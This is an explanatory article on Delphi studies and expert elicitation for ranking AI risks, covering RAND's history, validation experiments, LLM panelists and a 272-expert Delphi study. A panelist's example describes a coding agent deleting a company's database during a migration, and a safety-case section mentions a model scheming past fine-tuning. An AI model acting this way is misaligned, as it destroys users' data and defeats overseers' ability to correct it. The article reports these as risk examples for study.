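# Expert elicitation and Delphi studies for identifying and ranking AI risks

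## How experts are asked to identify and rank AI risks

Expert elicitation is any planned way of collecting the judgments of knowledgeable people on a question that data cannot yet settle. Nuclear regulators have used it for decades to estimate the chances of accidents that have never happened. Governments, researchers, insurers and standards bodies now use it to decide which AI risks deserve attention first.

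Most everyday risks can be estimated without expert elicitation because there are past cases to count. A motor insurer, for example, can compare the claims of young and old drivers. Some AI harms can also be counted, since voice-cloning fraud and biased hiring tools leave victims and sometimes court files. But there is no record of past epidemics that began with a chatbot's advice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats this lack of history, for new capabilities and new ways of failing, as an immediate obstacle to putting numbers on AI risk, and offers expert elicitation and computer simulation as the two main remedies. The simulations may themselves use numbers that experts supplied.

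Money and attention are limited, and there are many possible risks to consider. General-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products) can go wrong wherever people use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts, cites an earlier synthesis of 74 frameworks that together listed 1,725 risks. No regulator can work on that many at once, so NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to triage. An organisation that follows the international standard ISO 31000 ranks its risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

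Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, divided the inputs to a decision into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has little or none; and opinion, which covers the broad middle ground. Expert judgment is opinion in this sense, and according to Dalkey, whatever an expert says in this middle ground has a reasonable probability of being false.

### Finding hazards and ordering them

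A hazard is a possible source of harm, and a risk is a hazard considered together with its likelihood and severity. Organisers ask experts both to find hazards and to rank risks. A good list of hazards is long and includes some that nobody else thought of. To rank risks, the experts all have to judge the same items on the same terms. *Ideometrics*, a review of methods for handling ideas, separates generating ideas from evaluating and prioritising them, and describes the Delphi method as relevant to both.

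Many ranking studies ask experts to rank risks but not to identify them. The organisers use a closed list, which they draw from the literature and fix before consulting the panel. Saeri's team, for example, used 24 risk domains taken from the synthesis of 74 frameworks. Fixing the list is sensible because a rating means little if each expert has a different item in mind. However, a hazard missing from the list gets no rating, and the published ranking will look just as complete without it. If the panel rates a listed hazard too low, others can at least dispute the rating.

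Ranking risks is different from forecasting them, although both can involve probabilities. A forecaster estimates the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes AI-assisted hacking as one of the most developed areas for this kind of elicitation in AI. Researchers measure how well a model performs on security tests, and experts translate the scores into estimates of risk. A ranking shows only the order of the risks. If one panel gives three hazards probabilities of 30, 20 and 10 percent, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1 percent, the panels rank the hazards identically but disagree tenfold about how likely each one is.

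Experts who agree on how likely and how severe two hazards are may still rank them differently. If one hazard has a 50 percent chance of killing ten people and another has a 1 percent chance of killing ten thousand, an expert who goes by likelihood will rank the first higher, while one who goes by expected deaths (5 against 100) will rank the second higher. Forecasts are also easier to check than rankings, because a forecast event can be seen to happen or not by its date, but no such test will show whether "loss of privacy" belonged above "environmental harm". Some studies combine forecasting and ranking. Saeri's experts assigned probabilities to levels of severity, and the researchers built a ranking from the results, cautioning that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

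### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questionnaire anonymously over two or more rounds. Between rounds, the experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own.

The Delphi method came out of RAND, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. RAND staff had studied expert predictions since the late 1940s, at first mainly to find better statistics for pooling them. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the method's distinctive step, which was to send the group's answers back to its members and ask again. According to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, from a German history column published by Heise, their panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Dalkey and Helmer asked them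 how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, a question on which there was no data.

The early Delphi work was secret, and the first journal article, Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, appeared only in 1963. In it they described the aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Dalkey later called the name somewhat misleading because he saw little that was oracular about the procedure, but it caught on. Khodyakov (2023), a RAND researcher, counted about 20,000 articles that use or discuss Delphi. Nearly two-thirds were in medical journals, so much of the practical advice available to AI researchers comes from people who write clinical guidelines.

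Khodyakov lists four features of the Delphi method: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to the participants and a statistical summary of their answers. Dalkey counted three, because he treated the rounds and the feedback as one. Each feature addresses a known problem with committees. Dalkey had noticed that the person who talks most in a meeting sways the group, and that how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Anonymity removes that advantage. It also lets people change their minds without losing face, and it weakens groupthink, which is agreement produced by pressure to conform rather than better reasons.

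Repeated rounds let the panel use what it learns. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, report that published studies run from two to seven rounds and that two or three usually suffice. With more rounds, people drop out, and some dissenters give in just to finish. Between rounds, organisers give the panel controlled feedback, which is a summary of its ratings and reasons. Dalkey wanted the control to cut out "noise", by which he meant talk that serves personal or group interests and doesn't help with the problem. It also gives the organisers some power, since they choose which reasons the panel sees. The statistical summary, usually a median or mean with some measure of spread, means that every member's last answer counts and that nobody has to sign a joint statement.

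In a classical Delphi study, the same panel identifies and ranks the issues. Members first name issues in an open round, and the organisers merge these into a list. Members then rate each item and explain their ratings, after which they see the group's results beside their own and may revise. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer fell outside the interquartile range, the middle half of the answers, was invited to defend or reconsider it.

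For example, five experts might rate one hazard on a severity scale with written levels of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Their first ratings are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, and their ratings after feedback are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 |
| Median (middle rating) | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Lowest to highest | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
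| Middle three ratings | 2 to 5 | 3 to 4 |

After the feedback, the median is still 4 and the spread is narrower, so the panel agrees more, but that does not show that the hazard deserves a 4. Suppose later events show that it deserved a 2. The median was then off by two points both before and after the feedback, and the expert who correctly started at 2 has moved to 3. Dalkey made the same point about his own method, writing that convergence is undesirable if it moves a group away from the correct answer. In 1968, RAND ran a large set of experiments on whether feedback usually helps.

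Whether the five experts reached consensus depends on the consensus threshold, the rule the organisers set for when a panel counts as agreeing. If 60 percent of ratings must be 4 or higher, the panel passes in round one. If 75 percent must be, it fails in both rounds. If the middle half of the ratings may span no more than one point, it fails in round one and passes in round two. Researchers use both types of rule, so a report of consensus means little until the reader knows which rule was applied. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which maps existing reviews of the method, cites one review in which the required share of agreement ranged from 20 to 100 percent across studies. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports that roughly 26 percent of Delphi studies never define consensus.

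Ratings can also converge because panelists drop out. Khodyakov and colleagues write that losing half the panel or more is not rare. If the two low raters in the example had quit after round one, the remaining ratings would be 4, 5 and 5, with a median of 5 and hardly any spread, even though nobody had changed their mind.

A policy Delphi is a Delphi study designed to bring out the range of positions and the reasons for them, rather than to produce agreement. Its organisers recruit up to about fifty people with opposed and even extreme views, and let them propose and reword the options during the study. The results show who disagrees with whom and why.

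### Other ways of asking

A one-time survey gives people a questionnaire once and no feedback, so respondents who misread a question have no chance to correct their answers. It measures opinion in a population, such as researchers who publish on machine learning, at one point in time. Surveys are cheaper than Delphi studies and can reach thousands of people. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend them over Delphi when a question needs a large, representative sample, which a hand-picked panel cannot provide.

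A risk perception survey is a one-time survey that asks leaders, experts or the public which risks worry them most. AI is often listed alongside risks such as war, inflation and floods, so the survey ranks it against them by level of concern. Even a single group can rank risks differently by concern and by estimated harm. When Saeri's experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th, but it ranked 20th by severity. Part of the reason may be that all the experts picked from the whole list but rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

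A multi-criteria method scores options on several criteria and combines the scores into one ranking using explicit weights or rules. Suppose experts score hazard A 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and hazard B 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity. With equal weights, B ranks first, by 3.5 to 3.0. With 70 percent of the weight on likelihood, the same scores put A first, by 3.4 to 2.9. The method's appeal is that critics can see and dispute the weights, though someone still has to choose them.

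In a workshop or negotiation, people meet and talk until they have a text they can accept. The result is usually a list or statement, often unranked, and it can carry authority that a questionnaire lacks. EU law, for instance, uses the term "systemic risk" for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, so officials need an agreed account of which hazards the term covers. But meeting in person brings back the influences that Delphi removes, such as status, stamina and the wish to get along. Some methods combine private ratings with discussion. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which medical researchers use to judge treatments, 9 to 18 experts rate in private, meet for a day or two to discuss their disagreements, and rate again.

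### Choices that shape the ranking

In any format, the organisers make several decisions before the experts answer, and each can change the ranking. The most obvious is whom to put on the panel. Khodyakov and colleagues note that critics have faulted Delphi for low replicability and for its sensitivity to who the panelists are. Helmer thought that "extreme specialists" made poor panelists and preferred people with a broader view. Such people are hard to find for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, reports a lack of expertise spanning AI development and the fields where harm would occur. A virologist, for example, may know nothing about how language models fail. Some researchers have tried using language models as panelists instead. *Scalable Delphi* cites one such study, in which the simulated ratings correlated only moderately with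 human ones and had a positive bias.

Both the wording of the list and its gaps affect the ranking. If the organisers split "cyberattacks" into three entries and ask experts to name their top three concerns, the votes are divided and each entry ranks lower than a single combined entry would. Examples on the form can cause anchoring, in which a first number or example influences later judgments. The feedback in a Delphi study can do the same, because everyone sees the first-round median before answering again.

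The description of harm also affects how experts rank risks. On the scale that Saeri's team used, a catastrophe meant, among other things, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but exceeded the financial threshold. An expert who thinks first of money will therefore call many more hazards catastrophic than one who thinks first of deaths, though both will have used the scale correctly. The time horizon matters too. The study's five-year horizon favors sudden harms over slow ones, such as the gradual loss of a skill that people have handed over to machines, which would have time to catch up over fifty years.

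The last step is to combine the experts' ratings. Suppose five experts rate one hazard 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and all of them rate another 2. The second hazard ranks higher by median (2 against 1), but the first ranks higher by mean (2.6 against 2). The ranking of a hazard that only a few panel members consider serious can therefore depend on a calculation that most readers won't check.

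## What experiments show about group judgment

The most famous Delphi experiment showed that experts' estimates can converge, but it cannot show whether the method works. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to pick American industrial targets as a Soviet planner would, and to estimate how many bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount (quoted in Skulmoski et al., 2007). The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, a hundredfold spread. According to Heise, later rounds narrowed the range to between 167 and 360, about a twofold spread. The attack never happened, so there is no correct number to compare with the answers. Dalkey and Helmer also had no second panel that answered again without feedback.

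### Tests against known answers

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND turned to questions whose answers were in an almanac, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The team paid students, mostly from UCLA, who did not know the answers but could make an informed guess. Each group typically answered 20 questions, saw the median and the quartiles (the cutoffs for the lowest and highest quarters of the answers), and answered again. The team then checked whether the group's median had moved closer to the truth. First guesses at the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

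| What happened between the two answers | Median closer | Unchanged | Median further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members saw the median and quartiles (all groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Members waited a day, with no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Members waited half an hour, with no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Members discussed the questions in twos and threes, after a round of feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |

After feedback, 64 percent of the medians that changed moved closer to the truth, and none of the eleven groups had more changes for the worse than for the better. Reconsidering answers without feedback did not improve them. But the gain from feedback was small, and the spread of answers shrank much more than the error did. Dalkey thought there was good reason to say the panels had converged too much. The narrow range at the end of a Delphi study therefore makes the panel look better informed than it is.

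The evidence against face-to-face meetings is weaker. Dalkey had two groups of five graduate students alternate between discussion and anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a 1966 dissertation by Campbell, graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the groups that worked as they liked on 2. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique published by RAND, Sackman objected that Campbell's discussion groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, conditions few real committees would accept. He also cited a 1970 study by Farquhar in which groups that met in person did substantially better than Delphi groups at a complex software estimate.

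Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave eight groups of about 20 people questions about the near future. They found Delphi at least as effective on these questions as on factual almanac questions. The prediction task was somewhat closer to expert forecasting, but the panelists were still students and recent graduates, and the outcomes arrived soon enough to check.

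### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman read about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments and companies drop the method until experiments had established its validity. He mainly objected that its consensus came from group suggestion. He compared it to Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, in which people in a dark room judged how far a point of light had moved. The light only seemed to move, and people who heard each other's estimates soon settled on a shared figure. Sackman thought that a Delphi panel facing a vague question about the distant future was in much the same position.

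Sackman also doubted that expertise made much difference. In a Canadian Delphi study of home communications, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar answers. In an older RAND test of short-term predictions, the better-informed half of the forecasters got 56 percent right and the other half 50 percent. As a panellist himself, Sackman once timed a round and found that he had answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each. He told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers.

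Defenders of Delphi replied to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were poor but argued that Sackman had confused the technique with bad applications of it. Sackman's case was vulnerable to this criticism because he had conceded that his verdict on most published results was "suggested, but not proven". Some of his evidence was also informal, such as a classroom exercise in which his own students roughly reproduced an expert panel's ordering of future inventions.

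Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi outperformed statistical groups, which pool people's separate answers without any interaction, in 12 studies, did worse in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary discussion groups, it did better in 5, worse in 1 and tied in 2. They found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured procedures. These counts don't measure the size of the gains. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original concept in ways that make the results hard to generalise. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that validation studies are few and often omit the relevant conditions.

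Delphi usually beats simple averaging on questions with known answers. This doesn't settle the concern raised by the light in the dark room, because Sackman was worried about questions where nothing pulls the panel toward the truth, and many AI hazards raise such questions. Rankings also contain value judgments, such as how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. Dalkey's experiments covered only factual questions, but he mentioned some evidence that people hardly converge at all when stating personal values.

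### How a panel goes wrong

An example on a form, such as "for example, 10 percent", can anchor a panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid within five years, even if it is only there to explain the format. Sackman drew on a 1938 study by McGregor, who asked people to forecast the size of the American Communist Party. People given no figures guessed about ten times too high, while those given the true figures for earlier years came close. McGregor also supplied figures that he had multiplied by five, and Sackman took the resulting forecasts as proof of how easily an organiser can manipulate a panel.

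The first-round median then becomes a second anchor, even in an anonymous study. Dalkey found that the likelihood of a panelist changing an answer rose almost linearly with its distance from the median, until the answers became very extreme. If the median is 5 percent, a panelist who wrote 40 may move because the others could know something, which is sensible, or because it is uncomfortable to be the odd one out.

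Status affects a panel before it starts, through recruitment. Organisers tend to invite people they know, and Sackman noted that famous experts attract less famous ones, so a panel can fill up with people who already think alike. In a small field, members may also recognise a well-known colleague's argument in the written feedback.

Panelists also tire over repeated rounds. Some drop out, and *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) cites reports of Delphi studies that lost more than 90 percent of their panel. Others give in to spare the group another round. Either way, the views of a small minority are most at risk of being lost.

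### Who revises, and what moves them

Feedback can still help if the less accurate members are the ones who change their answers. Dalkey split each group into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts had been more accurate in the first round. Suppose the true answer is 100, the holdouts average 110 and an equal number of swingers average 200, so the group's mean is 155. If the swingers see this mean and lower their average to 160, the group's mean falls to 135. That is closer to the truth, even though the members have learned only what the others think.

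The same shift can also make the group less accurate. If the true answer is 200, the swingers were right before they moved, and their move increases the group's error from 45 to 65. This could easily happen on an AI panel if most members come from one field and the few who understand the hazard come from another. Dalkey described each person as pulled toward both the median and the true answer, with the pull toward the median much stronger. He also found that when a group started out very accurate, its changes tended to make it less accurate.

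Dalkey found no sign that sending panelists written reasons between rounds helped more than sending only the median. In one experiment, panelists whose answers fell outside the middle half had to explain them, and the whole group read a summary. The group's accuracy improved no more than that of a control group that saw only numbers. In another, the answers were best in the second round and got worse once reasons were circulated, though that experiment had no control group for the reasons. He suspected that adding more opinions soon stops helping, but that factual information might be different.

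In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave panelists a relevant fact along with the group's median and quartiles. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and more people changed their answers. The researchers also tried replacing the median and quartiles with only the percentile of each panelist's answer within the group. Dalkey had hoped this would weaken the pull of the median, but it brought no improvement.

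The students who answered almanac questions had little private knowledge to put into their reasons, so specialists might gain more from reading each other's. Even so, the results suggest that a panel on AI risks would benefit from seeing test results and incident records between rounds, as well as a digest of comments. The organisers would have to choose which facts to circulate, and McGregor's false figures show that a bad choice can do harm.

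### Better ways to combine judgments

The simplest protection is to have every member write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. Delphi does this in its first round, and a committee can do it with slips of paper. These private answers should be kept and published, since they are the only ones the group has not influenced.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, which combines private estimates with group discussion. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses why they differ. This often reveals a misunderstanding. In the power grid example, one expert may have counted a one-hour outage in a single city, while another counted only a national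 blackout lasting days. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these, so the experts don't have to agree.

Dalkey asked some students for a low, a middle and a high value instead of a single number. Their group median improved on 14 of 20 questions after feedback, compared with 7 in a control group. In a second trial, with 30 students and no control group, the median improved on 10 questions and got worse on only 1. He thought the results encouraging, although in the first trial he had also changed the form of the feedback. Discussion did less well, helping about as often as it hurt in a trial close to the IDEA order, with private estimates, feedback, discussion in small groups and private estimates again (last row of the table above). Specialists from different fields would have more to tell each other than those students did.

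Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, instead weighted experts by their performance on test questions, to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. Experts answer these along with the real questions. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95 percent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20 test questions.

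Suppose instead that five true values land in each of the four intervals. Ten of the 20 then fall outside the expert's ranges, when only two should have, so this expert is badly overconfident. Cooke's statistic is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of test questions, s is the observed share in each interval and p is the expected share. Here it is about 20.4. Under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance about once in 7,000 times, and that probability is the calibration score. Cooke multiplies it by an information score that rewards narrow ranges, because experts could otherwise stay calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

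Using test questions to identify the better experts works only if skill on those questions carries over to the real ones. It partly does when the questions are of the same kind. Dalkey compared students' accuracy on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions and found correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, so the students did differ in skill, though luck also played a large part. Asking people how confident they are is easier but worked badly. In several experiments Dalkey picked out the more confident members, and they were never more accurate than the whole group. The group's average confidence was more useful, because errors were smaller on questions where members felt surer on average.

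Good test questions are hard to write for AI hazards. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions of the same volcano, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics. Organisers have to ask about related quantities, such as a model's score on a hacking test or the number of fraud reports last year. An expert may answer these well without knowing how a power company would respond to an attack. Benchmark questions would also favour machine-learning researchers, giving their judgments more weight on hazards that depend on epidemiology or banking. The figures go out of date within months, and experts who follow the field may already know them. Short-term forecasts would avoid that last problem, but a good record over six months is weak evidence of skill at judging a hazard that may take twenty years to appear. Value judgments have no true answer to score experts against.

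### How many panelists, and how different

Dalkey drew artificial groups of different sizes from his students' answers and found that the average error was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he had. The answers of larger groups also differed less from one another, so a second panel of the same size was more likely to repeat the first one's answer. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. If the errors were only random scatter, a group four times as large would have half the error, but Dalkey's groups missed by more than scatter alone would explain.

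Speed and Metwally argue for much smaller panels. In their studies of exercise training, six senior coaches and academics were enough to produce every kind of reason. This is consistent with Dalkey, because it takes fewer people to list the reasons than to get a stable average. A panel that puts numbers on hazards needs more members, but one that only has to find them could perhaps be small, though a single facilitator coded the reasons in these studies and exercise training is a more familiar subject than AI.

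Dalkey thought that including less knowledgeable people did little harm, since they are the most likely to improve after feedback and may know something the best expert doesn't. But Speed and Metwally concluded that including such people risked distorting the result. They compared their senior strength-training panel with eight less experienced practitioners, whose ratings pointed the same way as the seniors' 65 percent of the time but whose reasoning matched only 38 percent of the time. Because they used the senior panel's opinion as the standard, they measured disagreement with the seniors, not error. The case for a mixed AI panel rests mostly on logic. A machine-learning researcher and a grid engineer are likely to be wrong in different directions, while ten machine-learning researchers may all be wrong in the same one. None of these experiments tested this idea on hazards with a known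 outcome.

### Language models on the panel

Because panels are expensive and people drop out, researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. Speed and Metwally had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise evidence and give its own ratings beside the human ones. They first had it answer the questions behind six published expert statements on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and back pain, and told it to use only public sources from before each statement. Their results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions, but their discussion gives 84 percent of 32 items. The model may also have learned the statements' conclusions in training, since all six were public by 2024 and a prompt cannot remove what a model has already learned.

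They then put 20 questions about insomnia to Gemini and to six clinicians, and Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the clinicians' majority on 19. The exception was a newer class of sleeping pill, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the clinicians worried about the lack of long-term data. Gemini's reasons never included experience or practicality, as the clinicians' often did. That gap is serious for AI risks, because much of what a human panel can add is knowledge of how hospitals, banks and power companies behave in practice. Both tests measured agreement with humans, so a model that repeated the experts' mistakes would have scored well.

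Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced the human panel with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The copies estimated probabilities for doubts about a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They were given 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. After seeing a summary of each other's answers, they answered again, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave the most weight to copies that had changed their answers least. Dalkey's finding that holdouts were more accurate gives that rule some support, although a copy may keep its answer without being more accurate.

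Barrett and colleagues tested the simulated panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who had access to more recent news. Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40 percent of the events happened, a forecaster who said 40 percent every time would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which events were more likely. The simulated panel avoided extreme probabilities more than the humans did. The copies were wrong more often when they disagreed more, but this pattern just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

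The researchers then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning a safety case for AI-assisted hacking. Seven of the answers were between 62 and 73 percent, including 67 percent for the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The eighth doubt, that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning, got 19 percent. Ten repeat runs gave nearly the same figures, which Barrett and colleagues count as a strength because outsiders can reproduce the result. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so repeating the run cannot reveal an error common to all of them. No human panel rated the same eight doubts, and the Metaculus questions provide little evidence of how well the model judges doubts of this kind. A newer model may well forecast better, but its ratings would also need to be compared with a human panel's.

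## The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 people to judge 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, wanted to compare AI risks with one another, whereas earlier surveys had mostly asked how dangerous AI is as a whole. They published the results in June 2026, along with the data and a selection of the panel's written comments.

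### Recruiting the panel

The researchers recruited experts through four channels. They emailed people in a database they had built from conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to suggest colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They could count replies only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20 percent) completed the survey. The other two channels supplied roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the panel, depending on whether the 163 completed one round or all three.

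To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job, such as AI policy work at a university or government agency, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. All but three of the 272 qualified through work experience, and 228 met both criteria.

Panelists then marked the risks they knew about and rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for those. The counts for the 24 risks add up to 2,296, so the average panelist claimed relevant knowledge of more than eight. The researchers did not check these claims. For each risk, the survey asked for two severity estimates, vulnerability ratings for 7 kinds of people and organisations and for 14 economic sectors, and responsibility ratings for the same 7 kinds. Someone who marked eight risks was therefore asked for more than 200 ratings, about as many as in the round that Sackman rushed through, though these panelists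 could spread the work over three rounds.

In each later round, panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings and the anonymized reasons others had given. The survey also filled in their earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an old rating the easiest choice. Overall, 214 people (79 percent) finished all three rounds, which is good for a method that often loses half its panel.

A language model summarised the comments, and panelists could open the full set underneath. On the risk that an AI system pursues its own goals, the summary mentioned experts who thought AI has no goals of its own. One panelist quoted that line and replied that if a coding agent deletes a company's database while trying to move it to a new system, the agent is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's. Some panelists changed their ratings after reading such arguments, including one who raised their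 rating of governments and regulators to "highly responsible". Another did not, writing, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

### The list of 24 risks

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks described in existing documents. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked their authors what the search had missed, and checked both the works these documents cite and the works that cite them. They recorded each risk with a quotation and a page number. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and it has grown since.

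To sort the risks, the team started with the existing classification that fit best and kept revising it until every risk had a place. This produced two systems. One sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the AI system's release. In the documents, AI systems cause 41 percent of the risks and humans cause 39 percent, and only 13 percent arise before release. The other system, which the Delphi study used, sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 categories.

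| Domain | Categories | Share of the 1,612 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems | 12% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams | 16% |
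| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 26% |

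The label "loss of consensus reality" means that people stop agreeing on basic facts because AI feeds each of them what they already believe. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Misalignment" means that AI systems act against human goals or values.

The source documents covered 8 of the 24 categories on average and 19 at most, so the Delphi panel worked from a broader list than any one document contained. The shares in the table show how often people have written about a risk, which is a poor guide to how much experts fear it. Competitive dynamics and loss of consensus reality each make up 1 percent of the database, yet the Delphi panel ranked one near the top for severity and the other among its most common concerns.

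Saeri and colleagues chose this list partly because its categories were designed not to overlap and to cover everything together. They concede in a footnote, however, that two of the categories do overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers harm that could come from what an AI system can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both.

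Panelists also put similar harms in different categories. One counted a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot as a harm of competitive dynamics, reasoning that companies compete to keep users talking. Another counted suicides linked to chatbots under loss of human agency. Panelists also differed over how to score risks that do harm by causing other risks. One gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because other categories already captured its effects. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Its score therefore depends heavily on whether an expert counts the risks it creates.

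### The severity scale

For each risk, each panelist spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. The researchers adapted the levels from an AI harm framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a scale by Simon Mylius. They described each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear below in shortened form.

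| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under 10,000 dollars | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million dollars | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million dollars | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion dollars | Authoritarian takeover |
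| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | 100 billion dollars or more | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven areas were damage to infrastructure, damage to property, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights and privacy. Any scale this broad has to treat very different things as equally bad, and this one puts a theft of 10,000 dollars on the same level as election interference. The researchers admit that the levels may not match across areas, and that a lasting worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They thought settling such comparisons would take a separate Delphi study.

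The lower levels also suit a single incident better than a worldwide risk over five years. One panelist noted that if generative AI puts 200 graphic designers who earn 50,000 dollars out of work for a year, the losses are well above 1 million dollars, which counts as substantial harm. Another gave "negligible" zero points for the devaluation of human effort, because graduates in software engineering had already lost more than 10,000 dollars. If the harm from many risks exceeds the bottom levels, the ratings fall mostly in the top three and the averages end up close together.

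The financial threshold for a catastrophe was 10 billion dollars until six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud. The researchers then raised it to 100 billion because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than 10 billion every year. They left the top of the severe level at 10 billion, so a loss of 50 billion dollars fits no level. They noticed the gap but decided that a sixth level would burden panelists for too little gain in precision. One panelist asked in the comments which level to choose for a loss between 10 and 100 billion dollars.

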